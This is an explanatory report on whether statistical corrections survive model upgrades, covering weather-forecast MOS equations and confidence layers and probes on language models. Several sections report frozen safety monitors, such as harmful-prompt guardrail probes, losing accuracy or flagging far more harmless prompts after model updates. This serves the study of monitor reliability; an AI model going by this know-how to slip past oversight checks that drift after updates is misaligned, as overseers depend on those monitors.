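Erickson and colleagues also looked for a repair that wouldn't require a long archive from the new model. They compared the temperatures inside the two models and found that both started from nearly identical values, but that the new model was consistently cooler after only 24 hours. If that error appeared within a day and then stayed about the same, yesterday's forecast for today would reveal it. They therefore replaced each temperature predictor with

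Tcorr = Tproj − (Tprev − T0)

Tproj is the new forecast for some future time. Tprev is the previous run's forecast for the present, and T0 is the model's starting value for the present, derived from current observations. The difference in brackets is the latest known error. Suppose yesterday's run predicted 12°C for this morning at some grid point, and this morning's starting value is 14°C. The model was 2°C too cold, so the correction raises a three-day forecast of 10°C to 12°C.

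If the model has a constant bias β, then both Tproj and Tprev contain β, and it cancels. The formula therefore gives the MOS equations roughly unbiased temperatures from either model, and nobody needs to know β in advance. But it also adds yesterday's random error to the forecast. If the random errors are independent, with standard deviation s in the one-day forecast and r in the forecast being corrected, the mean squared error of the predictor changes from

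β² + r² to s² + r².

The correction reduces the error only when the bias β is larger than s. With a bias of 2°C, s = 1.5 and r = 3, the typical error falls from 3.6°C to 3.4°C. With a bias of 1°C and the same s and r, it rises from 3.2°C to 3.4°C. The formula also does not correct changes in the spread of the forecasts.

Because of that added noise, the corrected predictors were less closely related to the observed temperature in the old data than the uncorrected ones were. The usual selection method, which picks the best predictors, would therefore have chosen the uncorrected ones, which were about to shift. Erickson and colleagues instead forced the corrected temperatures into the equations and removed the uncorrected ones. They also had to give up the two-metre temperature, one of their best predictors, because the archive of test runs lacked its starting values.

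They fitted a control set of equations to the same years, 1997 to 2000, with the original predictors, to separate the effect of the formula from that of new training data. In the spring test, the equations with corrected predictors gave more accurate maximum temperatures than either the control or the official equations when all were applied to the new model. At most ranges, the corrected equations were nearly as accurate as the official equations on the old model. The correction also reduced the cold bias by about 1.5°F at all but the shortest range. The advantage was smaller at long range, where a one-day error is a less reliable indication of the model's bias and random errors are larger.

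A month in spring was little evidence for changing an official forecast, so they continued the comparison from 16 May to 31 August, with the new model now in service. The corrected version remained accurate and fairly unbiased. Its only information about the new model was a single day's error, but its success also depended on the fault being simple, a steady cooling that affected only temperatures and set in within a day.

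### The 2006 replacement of the Eta model

Five years later, on 20 June 2006, NCEP replaced an entire regional model, the Eta, with the Nonhydrostatic Mesoscale Model (NMM). It changed the system that prepared the model's starting conditions on the same day. According to DiMego (2006), in *WRF-NMM & GSI Analysis To Replace Eta Model & 3DVar in NAM*, the modellers were short of time, so they had tuned the NMM's physics to reproduce the Eta closely. One might have expected the old MOS equations to keep working as a result.

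MDL tested this from March to May 2006 by applying the Eta equations to the NMM's forecasts at 335 sites. The results, which Antolik and Baker, in *On the Ability to Develop MOS Guidance with Short Dependent Samples*, describe, differed a great deal from one element to another:

| Element | Old equations on the new model, compared with the old model |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Mean absolute error up by as much as 0.5°F, or up to 25% at the shortest ranges |
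| Dewpoint | Accuracy less affected than for temperature, bias clearly better |
| Chance of rain in six hours (March and April only) | Brier score worse by about 5% at most, and only at longer ranges |
| Other elements with pooled equations | Generally even smaller differences than for rain |

Despite the temperature loss, the NMM's uncorrected temperatures performed about as well as the Eta's overall in DiMego's comparison for January to May 2006, and better at night in the eastern states. The National Weather Service's *Termination of Eta-Based MOS Products* says the failed test "implies nothing about the quality" of the new system, only that its errors differed from the Eta's.

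The 2006 test finished too late to influence much. In 2001, MDL's results had reached the modellers two months before the switch, in time for them to find the snow error. But DiMego's decision brief of 7 June 2006 refers to the "late discovery" of the MOS problem, and users learned of it on 9 June, four days before the planned switch. The National Weather Service's *Impact on Eta Based MOS Guidance with Implementation of Non-Hydrostatic Mesoscale Model* (2006) says this was less notice than the service's own policy required. The service kept an Eta model running for MOS while MDL worked on a replacement.

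### Why rain probabilities suffered less than temperatures

MDL fits temperature equations separately for each station. Rain is less frequent, so MDL pools rain data from many stations with similar climates and fits one equation for the whole group. Antolik and Baker argue that pooled equations are less finely tuned to individual places, and so less sensitive to local changes in the model.

Suppose, for example, that the old model is 3° too cold at a valley station and 1° too cold at a hill station. Separate equations add 3° and 1° and get both right, while a pooled equation adds 2° at both and leaves an error of 1° at each. If the new model is 1° too cold in the valley and 3° too cold on the hill, the pooled equation becomes the more accurate one, because its error is still 1° at each station while the separate equations are now wrong by 2°.

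Pooling doesn't give this protection when the model changes by the same amount everywhere. If the new model were 2° warmer than the old one at both stations, the forecasts from both kinds of equation would be 2° warmer too. So the explanation works best for changes that vary from place to place, such as the NMM's new representation of terrain.

Antolik and Baker also mention a rival explanation, which is that temperature equations rely heavily on the model's lowest levels, the ones modern upgrades most often alter. The 2006 test can't separate this from the effect of pooling, because the elements with single-station equations also used more predictors from those levels.

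Neither explanation fully fits the dewpoint results. MDL fitted the dewpoint equations station by station, together with the temperature equations and with the same predictors, yet dewpoint accuracy suffered less and the bias improved. Antolik and Baker suggest that the NMM may have forecast moisture better, or that the result was luck. DiMego's figures partly support the first suggestion, since the NMM's uncorrected dewpoints were lower than the Eta's. The old MOS dewpoints were too high during the test, so feeding drier forecasts into the same equations would have brought them closer to the observed values, much as the cooling in February 2001 had improved the temperatures. If so, the improvement came from two errors partly cancelling, and a wetter or drier season could undo it.

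The scores may also understate the risk to the rain forecasts. Shifting every probability in a calibrated forecast by an amount d raises its Brier score by d². A score of 0.08 is within the range that Antolik and Baker plot, and 5% of that is 0.004, which corresponds to shifting every probability by about six percentage points. A user who acts when the chance of rain passes some threshold could notice a shift of that size. MDL's test of a 2010 upgrade included a more direct check. For thunderstorms, *GFS MOS Parallel Evaluation 2010* (2010) lists Brier scores and also reliability diagrams, which plot how often an event happened against its forecast probability.

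MDL still used the difference between elements in planning the switch, giving priority to new equations for temperature, dewpoint and wind, which it fitted to data from both models. For less frequently observed elements with pooled equations, the National Weather Service's *Replacement of Eta-Based MOS with new NAM-based MOS Products* (2008) proposed applying the old Eta equations to the NMM until MDL had enough data to refit them.

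### How far a short test can be trusted

A good result on one upgrade is weak evidence about the next, because upgrades have varied widely in how much they harm forecasts made with the old equations. When NCEP changed how it started a regional model in 2000, temperature errors stayed comparable up to 36 hours ahead but were about 4% worse at 60 hours in the cool season (National Weather Service, 2000). When the global model's resolution changed in 2002, MDL tested the old equations for three months and found practically no difference in temperature or rain forecasts. According to the review *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), the effects are expected to differ substantially by weather element and context.

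A month-long test at 330 stations produces about 10,000 forecasts for each range, but these provide much less information than 10,000 independent forecasts would, because a single mass of cold air can affect hundreds of stations for several days. A test in July would also miss an error over snow that shows up in March, and the 2006 test covered only spring. Antolik and Baker expect results to vary with the season, the region and the weather during the test. For rare events, such as very low visibility, a month may contain too few cases at most stations to draw any conclusions.

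MDL later ran a much longer test before NCEP replaced the NMM, applying the existing equations to the successor model's forecasts for two full six-month seasons, from April 2010 to March 2011. In MDL's *NAM MOS Parallel Evaluation 2011* (2011), Antolik and Monarski report that the change barely affected forecasts of wind and rain probability, but made forecast temperatures and dewpoints slightly too low, generally by less than 1°F. The effects were larger in the cool season, so a test run only in spring or summer could have understated them. They also eliminated the regional forecasts' advantage over MOS forecasts based on the global model, but Antolik and Monarski didn't think they justified delaying the switch.

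Even a year-long test depends on having both models available. In 2001, MDL expected its comparison to end on the day of the switch, when the old model would stop running. After that, it could still measure the error of its forecasts, but could not tell what the error would have been without the upgrade.

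## How well language-model confidence layers carry over to a changed model

Language-model researchers have run few tests like MDL's, which applied an old correction to a new model before the switch. The closest experiments mostly use open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and many of the layers they test are probes that detect harmful prompts rather than wrong answers. But the experiments cover a wide range of changes, from rounding a model's weights to replacing the model with another company's.

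### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. The model learns nothing new, so an old confidence layer should have a good chance of still working. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models to detect four things, including harmful requests and personal information in prompts. The probes were then frozen and run on altered versions of the same models. After quantisation, the median AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.006, and only 1.9% of the probes lost 0.05 or more.

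The confidence ranking mostly carries over, but calibration may not. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. At 16 bits, a model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average confidence of 68%, an accuracy of 49% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.182. At 4 bits, its ECE rose to 0.332 because accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same. The ECE of a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 0.240 to 0.284. The experiment didn't test a correction carried over from 16 bits, but one that removed the smaller model's original error would have left an ECE of roughly 0.15 at 4 bits.

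These models are tiny, and larger ones may suffer less. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found only minor changes in average confidence for most combinations of model and question set, with bigger drops for a few. This is only weak evidence that larger models suffer less, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model's confidence hardly changed either.

Refitting a confidence layer to a quantised model seems to work. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) has a model decline to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, which is chosen to keep the risk of a wrong answer under 10%. When the threshold was fitted separately at 16, 8 and 4 bits, the risk stayed under 10% for all three models. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier work that successfully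 recalibrated quantised models. Neither result shows how badly the 16-bit threshold would have done at 4 bits.

*Bits or permutations?* also tried a method with no fitted parameters that could become outdated. The model is given each question with the options in four orders, and its probabilities are averaged, which lowers the confidence whenever its choice depends on the order. At 4 bits, this reduced the ECE to 0.087 for the smaller model and 0.086 for the larger.

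### Later stages of the same training run

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, which introduced CoCal, the small network trained on a policy model's hidden states, provides the most direct test. The researchers saved Qwen3-8B after 40, 80 and 120 steps of reinforcement learning on maths, with a CoCal layer for each stage, and tried each layer on the other two versions of the model. Across these six mismatched combinations, AUROC was between 0.869 and 0.893 and ECE between 0.092 and 0.119. The mismatched layers did nearly as well as the layer trained for the final model, which had an AUROC of 0.896 and an ECE of 0.096 on that model.

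This test was easier than a real upgrade for two reasons. First, each layer trains on all the responses up to its own stage, so in the three of the six combinations that put a later layer on an earlier model, the layer had already trained on that model's responses. Only the other three, which put an earlier layer on a later model, resemble an upgrade. Second, the model changed little between the stages. From step 40 to step 120, its accuracy went from 87% to 86% on the 500-problem set and from 39% to 47% on AIME 2024, so the meaning of a given score was unlikely to change much.

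The frozen probe in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* lost much more during a run of reinforcement learning, as described earlier. It started from the base model, before any reinforcement learning, and it tracked information in the prompt rather than correctness. Either difference could explain why it did worse than CoCal.

### Fine-tuning and new releases

Fine-tuning reduced the performance of Duan's probes far more than quantisation did. After LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the median AUROC fell by 0.037, and 43% of the probes lost 0.05 or more. When the matrices were trained on top of a quantised model, the median drop in AUROC was 0.057.

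How much an update damaged a probe depended on what the probe detected. Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 8% of the probes that separated dangerous requests from safe ones that only sound dangerous. The personal-information probes were weaker before the updates, with a median AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.99. Many probes for wrong answers also start at 0.85 or below, so updates may well damage them too, although Duan didn't test any.

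In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on only 256 examples of refusals lowered the performance of ordinary probes by 8.1 points. The paper proposes probes that instead measure how close a hidden state is to those of a fixed set of reference inputs. On Qwen2.5-3B, the average loss for the better version of these probes never exceeded 5 points.

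Fine-tuning can also change how informative a signal is. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) found that after fine-tuning, uncertainty measures based on a model's outputs became better at flagging false answers in almost every setting, while linear probes gave mixed results. A layer that doesn't use hidden states therefore still needs checking, even if its signal has improved.

What about the updates that developers actually release? *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* applied its frozen probe for harmful prompts to 16 public updates of open models. The threshold was supposed to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Two of the updates appear twice, with a second set of prompts, which makes 18 tests:

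| Share of harmless prompts flagged after the update | Tests |
|---|---|
| At least doubled | 10 |
| Changed by less than a factor of two | 7 |
| Halved or lower | 1 |

In the worst case, the share rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a check on ranking would have passed all 18. Eight of the ten doublings were in the first half of the study. However, the halves differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so the experiment can't show which kind of update is safer.

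It also can't explain why Duan's rankings worsened so much more. The same researchers fine-tuned a Mistral model with LoRA nine times, and the median loss of AUROC was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's. Their model, data and amounts of training all differed from Duan's.

A confidence layer has to be right along its whole scale, not just at one threshold like a guardrail. *Rankings survive, scales drift*, an anonymous conference submission, comes closer to testing this because its probes predict a vision-language model's errors. Further training of the model mostly shifted all of a probe's scores by a similar amount, which left their order intact. The submission removes this common shift by re-centring the scores on unlabelled inputs, but it also proves, as Afrin and Shihab do, that unlabelled scores alone can't be enough for every update.

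### The same starting model, trained another way

The CoCal paper also tests layers trained alongside plain RLVR on models trained with DCPO or RLCR, the two methods that teach the policy model to state its own confidence. These models started from the same Qwen3-8B, and each layer was applied to a model trained for the same number of steps. On the DCPO models, the transferred layer had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the model's stated confidence at steps 40, 80 and 120. On the RLCR models it did so at step 40, but the results at steps 80 and 120 were inconsistent. The paper plots those later results but doesn't give their values.

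The paper attributes this to RLCR changing the hidden states more, because RLCR trains the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty. The researchers cut each response off before that analysis, so the layer read only the solution, but the training could still have changed how the model writes solutions.

There is a simpler possibility, which is that the competition improved:

| RLCR model's own stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
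|---|---|---|
| Step 40 | 0.315 | 0.805 |
| Step 80 | 0.097 | 0.873 |
| Step 120 | 0.105 | 0.857 |

At step 40, almost any reasonable layer would have improved calibration. By step 80, the RLCR model's own confidence figures were about as well calibrated as CoCal's were on the model it was built for, so a layer carried over from that model could do worse than the RLCR model's own figures even if the layer itself had not got worse. Refitting the layer to the RLCR model's responses would show which explanation is right. If the refitted layer did much better than the original, the hidden states had probably changed, and if it did about the same, there was little left to correct.

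### A different model altogether

Moving a probe directly between unrelated models fails. *CHORD* (2026) tested three published detectors of false answers on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral 3 8B. Because the hidden states of these models all have the same length, a detector trained on one model ran on the other two without errors, but its AUROC dropped to nearly the level of guessing.

A learned map can convert the new model's hidden states into a form that the old confidence layer can use. *HalluWord* (2026) fitted a regression from each new model's hidden states to the old model's, using about 80,000 answers that both models had processed, without labels for which were correct. Over 30 transfers among six vision-language models, the old probe's F1, which combines the share of false statements it catches with the share of its alarms that are justified, averaged 84.9%. However, all six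 models were given the same prewritten answers, so the test shows that the old probe works on the new model's mapped hidden states, but not whether its probabilities fit the mistakes the new model makes in its own answers.

The alternative raised earlier, a probe on a different model's hidden states, requires running that second model over every response the policy model writes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested this with five models and found that a probe's AUROC on other models' text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's text. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) likewise found that the size of the model reading the answer seemed to matter more than whether that model had written it. Both results concern how well the probes rank outputs, so they don't show whether the confidence scores are calibrated.

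### How much successive versions differ

Other studies include no correction layer but measure the changes one would have to handle. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) examined six updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Average accuracy rose with every update, but each new version got some questions wrong that its predecessor had answered correctly. To find a signal that would flag these questions, they tested the new model's confidence and several measures of how much the two versions' outputs or hidden states differed.

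No signal was best on every task. Confidence did best on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while comparing the two versions' token probabilities more often added useful information on harder maths and on code. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence separated those it got wrong from the rest with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 for the five updates between comparable models. When it wasn't known which questions the old model had answered correctly, the AUROC for detecting these new errors was only 0.59 to 0.63, probably because low confidence is a sign of wrong answers in general, and the old model had also got many of the same questions wrong.

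This matters most for a layer like APRICOT, which learns the kinds of question a model handles well. It will be overconfident on the lost questions, and it has no reliable signal for identifying them. A layer that uses the new model's confidence can identify them better, but that confidence is more informative after some updates than others. On school-level maths, the confidence's AUROC for detecting lost questions ranged from 0.62 to 0.78.

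Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. One of the three cases they discuss had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a set of 164 programming problems, which is three problems.

The best evidence on commercial models comes from a study that used them as peer reviewers. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. The models used the conference's official form, which rates papers from 1 to 4, and a rating of 3 or 4 counted as acceptance. On 183 randomly drawn submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 62% and Opus 5.5 accepted 10%. In six further comparisons, covering these two versions and two versions of Gemini, the later version's acceptance rate was 43 to 79 percentage points lower. Changing the prompt or the software around a model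 changed its acceptance rate by at most 25 points.

The order of the papers changed less than the acceptance shares did. On 57 papers, the two Opus versions' acceptance shares differed by 44 points, but their percentile rankings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. The order was much less stable between two versions of OpenAI's GPT Luna, where the correlation was 0.10 on a sample of about 24 papers.

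On that smaller sample, 31% of human reviewers' ratings favored acceptance, while Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. A correction fitted to make Opus 4.6 agree with people would lower its ratings. Applying the same correction to Opus 5.5 would lower ratings that are already harsher than people's.

Guo's experiment also shows a weakness of a permanent reader, which keeps the format of the layer's input the same but not its content. Guo removed the scores from both Opus versions' reviews and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate the remaining text. It put more than a third of Opus 4.6's critiques on the accepting side, but only 1% of Opus 5.5's. The newer model had written harsher reviews, listing a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for the older one.

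None of this shows which version is more accurate. Until ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December 2026, Guo can compare the models only with each other and with the early human reviews.

Newer versions of a model don't reliably improve, either. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, Lee and Wang (2026) gave models a real person's answers to one questionnaire and asked them to fill in another as that person would. They call a model calibrated if its simulated people show the same correlations between questionnaires as real people do. This kind of calibration is unrelated to confidence in an answer. Across three releases of Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, the average error in those correlations fell from 0.38 to 0.32, then rose to 0.40. The newest release got the direction of the relationship right for 10 of the 14 pairs of questionnaires,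 while the two older ones each got 13 right. A difference of three pairs is too small to establish that the newest model is worse, but it is a reason not to assume that it's better.

### A test on successive commercial releases

A company that has fitted a layer to one commercial model has three choices when the next version comes out: keep the layer, refit it or switch it off. The experiments above rarely compare all three, and the ones with commercial models have no layer. A suitable test wouldn't need any new methods:

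1. Collect questions with checkable answers and divide them at random into a fitting half and a test half.
2. While both versions are available, have each answer every question with the same prompt and settings, and mark the answers.
3. Fit one layer to the old version's answers on the fitting half, and a second layer of the same design to the new version's answers on the same questions.
4. On the test half, compare the new version's raw confidence, the old layer's output and the refitted layer's output, using the Brier score, ECE and AUROC.
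5. Run the old layer on the old version's test answers as well, to find out how good it was before the change.

Using the same questions throughout means that a difference between the versions can't come from a change in the mix of questions. The three scores in step 4 then answer separate practical questions:

| Comparison on the new version's answers | What it tells the company |
|---|---|
| Refitted layer against raw confidence | Whether the new version still needs a correction |
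| Old layer against raw confidence | Whether keeping the old layer is better than having none |
| Refitted layer against old layer | How much a refit would gain |

One number can express how much of the benefit survived:

share kept = (raw − old layer) / (raw − refitted layer)

For example, if the Brier score is 0.20 for the raw confidence, 0.17 with the old layer and 0.15 with a refitted layer, the old layer keeps 60% of the benefit, because it improves the score by 0.03 out of a possible 0.05. A negative share means that the old layer makes the score worse than the raw confidence does. The share is meaningless if the refitted layer barely improves on the raw confidence, because it is then a fraction of almost nothing.

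Xiao and colleagues report enough to do this calculation with ECE for the two models that their general layer was not fitted to. The raw ECE was 0.074 for Qwen3-32B and 0.042 for Phi-3-mini. Compared with the layers' figures given earlier, the general layer kept about 87% of the benefit for Qwen3-32B and more than 100% for Phi-3-mini. But the general layer was fitted to eight models, and a layer fitted to a single predecessor would probably keep less.

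The questions used to refit the layer have to be new to both versions of the model. Given only the titles of 60 papers with published decisions, Opus 5.5 recognised 28 and Opus 4.6 recognised one. Some of the newer version's apparent improvement on old public questions could come from memory, and a layer refitted to its answers to those questions would be too confident on new ones.

A test with more questions can detect smaller errors. If the new version is right 80% of the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), which is 2 percentage points for 400 questions and 1 point for 1,600. A test with 400 questions would easily detect a layer whose confidence is 20 points too low on average, but might miss one that is 3 points too low.

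The test would need to cover several upgrades, not just more questions on one, because the weather record and the probe tests both show that upgrades vary a lot. Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, which gives four successive upgrades, or ten older-newer pairs if customers can skip versions. The tester would need fixed, dated versions, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. An outsider could test layers that use stated confidence or agreement among repeated answers, but the provider would have to test layers that read hidden states.

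## Retraining the correction for the new model

The obvious remedy for an outdated correction is to fit a new one, but a good fit needs many past forecasts, and the new model has made very few on its first day in service. Whoever retrains the correction has to choose between using those few forecasts and using the large archive from the old model, whose errors were different.

The simplest correction is a single number, the model's average error. If the new model's average error differs from the old one's by d, keeping the old correction leaves a squared error of d², however large the archive is. A correction fitted to n forecasts from the new model has no such bias, but its random error has an average square of s²/n, where s is the standard deviation of a single forecast's error. The new fit is better once n exceeds s²/d².

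A regression has more to estimate. With k coefficients, the random part grows to roughly k × s²/n, so the developer needs about k times as many new cases. The table uses s = 3 °C, and the last column is for an equation like MDL's for maximum temperature, with ten predictors and a constant:

| Change in the model's average error | New cases needed, one number | New cases needed, eleven coefficients |
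|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 9 | 99 |
| 0.5 °C | 36 | 396 |
| 0.2 °C | 225 | 2,475 |

These are minimum figures because they treat every case as independent, and the errors on successive days are often similar.

The developer can also mix the two. If the new fit gets weight w and the old one gets 1 − w, the squared error of a one-number correction is (1 − w)²d² + w²s²/n, which is smallest at

w = d² / (d² + s²/n).

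At the break-even point the best weight is one half, and the mixture has half the squared error of either fit alone. But nobody knows d in advance, so any fixed schedule of weights relies on a guess about it.

### Blending old and new data

The Canadian Meteorological Centre designed its version of MOS, called updateable MOS, for a forecast model that keeps changing. The design depends on a convenient property of least squares, which is that it needs only certain totals and not the individual forecasts. For one predictor x and an observation y, the totals are the number of cases n and the sums of x, y, x² and xy:

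slope = (nΣxy − Σx Σy) / (nΣx² − (Σx)²)

With several predictors, the totals form a matrix of sums of squares and cross-products. The centre covered more than 700 stations. It kept separate matrices for each station, season, forecast range, weather element and model version, and added each day's figures to them. About once a week, a program chose the predictors again and refitted the equations. When the forecast model changed, the centre started new matrices and kept the old ones. To blend the two versions, the program multiplied each set of totals by a weight and added the results.

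The centre did not use cases from a new model until it had 30 of them (35 for rain). After that, it gave the new cases extra weight and kept enough old ones for a stable fit, which it judged to require about 300 cases. It stopped using the old model's cases entirely once it had 300 from the new model for temperature, 325 for wind or 350 for rain.

For rain, each new case could count for as much as 1.6 cases, and the old cases shared what was left of a total of 300. With 35 new cases at full weight and 500 old ones, the calculation is

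new model: 35 × 1.6 = 56

old model: 300 − 56 = 244, which is 244/500 = 0.49 per case.

Each new case counts 3.3 times as much as an old one, so cases from the new model have 19% of the influence, compared with 7% if all cases counted equally. The weight of 1.6 per new case must fall as more arrive, because at that weight 188 new cases would use up the total weight of 300 and leave no room for old data. The scheme keeps some old data until there are 350 new cases.

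A 19% share for the new model leaves most of the old correction in place. If the same weights applied to a temperature correction, and the old model was 2 °C too cold while the new one was right on average, the blended correction would add 1.6 °C. This fits the slight overcorrection by the blended equations after the change of September 2001. The old model also kept some influence into a second year, because the centre fitted separate equations for the warm and cold seasons, and its 198-day warm season supplied only one case a day.

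Mixing versions could also have weakened the relationships in the equations. The centre checked this after an earlier model change, in 1998. The program often chose completely different predictors after relatively little new data, then mostly adjusted the coefficients from week to week. The share of variation that the equations explained hardly changed during the transition, and the forecasts stayed better than the perfect-prog ones for temperature, rain and wind. Mixing hurt the wind forecasts most, possibly because the new model's finer grid changed the pressure differences between neighbouring points.

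US forecasters had to improvise something similar after June 2006, when the NMM replaced the Eta model and the old temperature equations worked badly on the new model's forecasts. As Antolik and Baker explain, MDL normally wanted at least two six-month seasons of forecasts from a stable model, but it had only one winter from the NMM. About halfway through that winter, on 19 December, NCEP had changed how the model handled clouds and convection.

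The two researchers began with forecasts of temperature and dewpoint at 49 stations, 18 to 30 hours ahead. They fitted one set of equations to the first half of the NMM's winter alone, and others to the same half-winter plus half or all of the Eta's previous winter. On the second half of the NMM's winter, the equations fitted to the longer, mixed samples had smaller errors. The same was true when they repeated the test with nearly a full winter from each model. However, the mixed equations' temperature forecasts had a larger average bias than those from the old Eta equations, although their typical error compared well.

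These tests each covered only about two or three months of weather, so Antolik and Baker later compared the mixed equations with NMM-only equations over the whole winter of 2007–08. The mixed equations were still better, but by no more than 0.2°F in temperature error, so the old data had added little, and having some NMM data mattered more. Over the 335 standard stations, the mixed equations clearly beat the old Eta equations for temperature, dewpoint and wind, and their temperature errors were close to or below those the Eta equations had achieved on the Eta itself. For rain, all three combinations scored about the same, as expected from the earlier finding that the pooled rain equations lost little accuracy after the change. The new system went into service in December 2008, two and a half years after the switch.

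*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* reports similar evidence from a language model. It trained some confidence layers on responses that Qwen3-8B wrote during the first 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 or 120 steps of its reinforcement learning, and others on the same number of responses to the same questions, all written by the finished model. Every layer was tested on the finished model. In seven of the eight comparisons, the layer trained on responses written during reinforcement learning had the lower ECE and the higher AUROC. The smaller sets contained no responses from versions close to the finished model, so responses from earlier, different versions were better training data than an equal number from the finished model itself.

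One likely reason is that those responses contain more mistakes. But all the versions came from one training run, and their hidden states evidently stayed compatible. Antolik and Baker similarly think mixing works only if the two models are "substantively similar", and that it would probably fail with models of very different design, such as the NMM and the American global model. Llama and Qwen are an extreme case, because the individual activations in their hidden states have no shared meaning. A layer that uses stated confidence or agreement among answers can be trained on mixed data from any two models, because its inputs at least have the same form.

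Whether to mix old and new answers depends on how much the model has changed, and the Canadian weights would be a poor choice after a large change. For example, suppose 75% of 500 answers from an old model at 95% confidence are right, as are 95% of 35 answers from a new model at the same confidence. The Canadian weights give a blended figure of 79%, which is 16 points too low. The 35 new answers alone give the right figure with a standard error of under 4 points, and under the formula for w they get 97% of the weight. If the share of right answers had risen only to 78%, the best weight for the new answers would be about 16%, close to the Canadian one. The Canadian schedule suits modest changes and equations with many coefficients, while a one-number correction can move to the new model much faster.

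### Using only the most recent data

A developer who uses a moving window doesn't have to choose weights. They refit the correction every day on, say, the latest 40 days of forecasts, so 40 days after a model change, none of the old model's forecasts remain in the window. Gneiting and colleagues used this method in 2005 when they proposed correcting an ensemble's centre and spread together.

Lang and colleagues tested it on a real change of model. On 8 March 2016, ECMWF made the grid of its ensemble finer, which altered the height of the model's ground. They chose this change because they expected it to affect temperature corrections more than most others. Their data covered 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, five each on the plains, in the Alpine foreland and in the mountains. They compared four ways of training the same correction for forecasts 12 to 72 hours ahead:

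| Method | Training data |
|---|---|
| Moving window | The latest 40 days |
| Restrained window | The same 40 days, but each day's fit takes only one step from the previous day's coefficients |
| Window plus earlier years | The latest 40 days, plus 81 days around the same date in earlier years |
| Seasonal curve | Four years of data, fitted once, with coefficients that vary smoothly through the year |

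They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends the average absolute error to forecasts of a whole distribution. The two methods that used several years of data had a median improvement of about 3 to 5% over the moving window. The 40-day fits were unstable, and in Innsbruck and Hamburg their coefficients jumped from week to week and differed between years in ways the researchers considered unrealistic. Limiting the daily changes to the coefficients made them smoother but improved the forecasts only slightly, and it made the forecasts worse in the mountains.

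The effect of the model change depended on the terrain:

| Test period | Multi-year methods against the window, plains and foreland | In the mountains |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the change | Better | Better, with the largest gains |
| First two years after the change | Better | No advantage |
| Third year after the change | Better | Better again |

The most surprising result, in the middle row, is that the seasonal curve gave better forecasts than the moving window outside the mountains. For those two years, the curve relied entirely on old-version forecasts, because it was fitted once, on the four years before the change. The moving window used only new-version forecasts after the first 40 days. The new ground heights had probably changed little outside the mountains, so d was small, and 40 days of data were too few to average out the noise. In the mountains, the change was large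 enough to cancel the advantage of a long record. By the third year, the four years of training data included two from the new version, and the multi-year methods did better again.

This result comes from one model change, one weather element and 15 stations, and Lang and colleagues warn that results may differ for other changes. They still see a use for the moving window when less than a year of data exists, which is usually the case for a new language model.

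For a language model, a window would hold the latest answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Its length should depend on how many mistakes it contains, because right answers alone aren't enough to determine how far to lower the confidence. If a model gets 95% of its answers right, a window of 40 answers contains two mistakes on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. With 100 answers, that chance falls to 0.6%. When a window contains no mistakes, the best-fitting temperature is zero, as Mattei and Loureiro showed, and the layer gives every answer full confidence.

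Lang and colleagues' multi-year window added old forecasts from the same time of year because a forecasting model's errors vary with the season. A language model's errors vary with the type of question, so a developer correcting its confidence in answers on tax law could similarly combine recent answers of all kinds with older ones on tax law.

### Making forecasts for the past

A weather service can also generate more data from the new model by running it from the recorded conditions on past dates and comparing these reforecasts with the weather that followed. This supplies years of training data before the new model goes into service.

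The meteorologists Hamill, Whitaker and Mullen argued for this in 2006, using reforecasts back to 1979, all from a 1998 version of the American global model. Their corrected rain forecasts from that version were more accurate than uncorrected forecasts from the higher-resolution 2002 version. Correction based on a long, consistent record therefore improved rain forecasts more than four years of work on the model did, at least when the newer forecasts were uncorrected.

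This approach takes a lot of computing time. The archive had 15 parallel forecasts for every day over 25 years, or about 137,000 two-week forecasts, and producing it was feasible partly because the model's grid was coarse. Doing the same with a current model at every upgrade would take computing time away from running the model itself.

Antolik and Baker think far less data, two or three years of reforecasts, is probably enough for most weather elements, provided the reforecasts come from the exact version of the model that will run in service. They also suggest running the model only every third or fourth day over a longer period. Twelve years of forecasts made every fourth day cover about 1,100 dates, the same as three years of daily forecasts, but they include four times as many winters and the cases are less alike.

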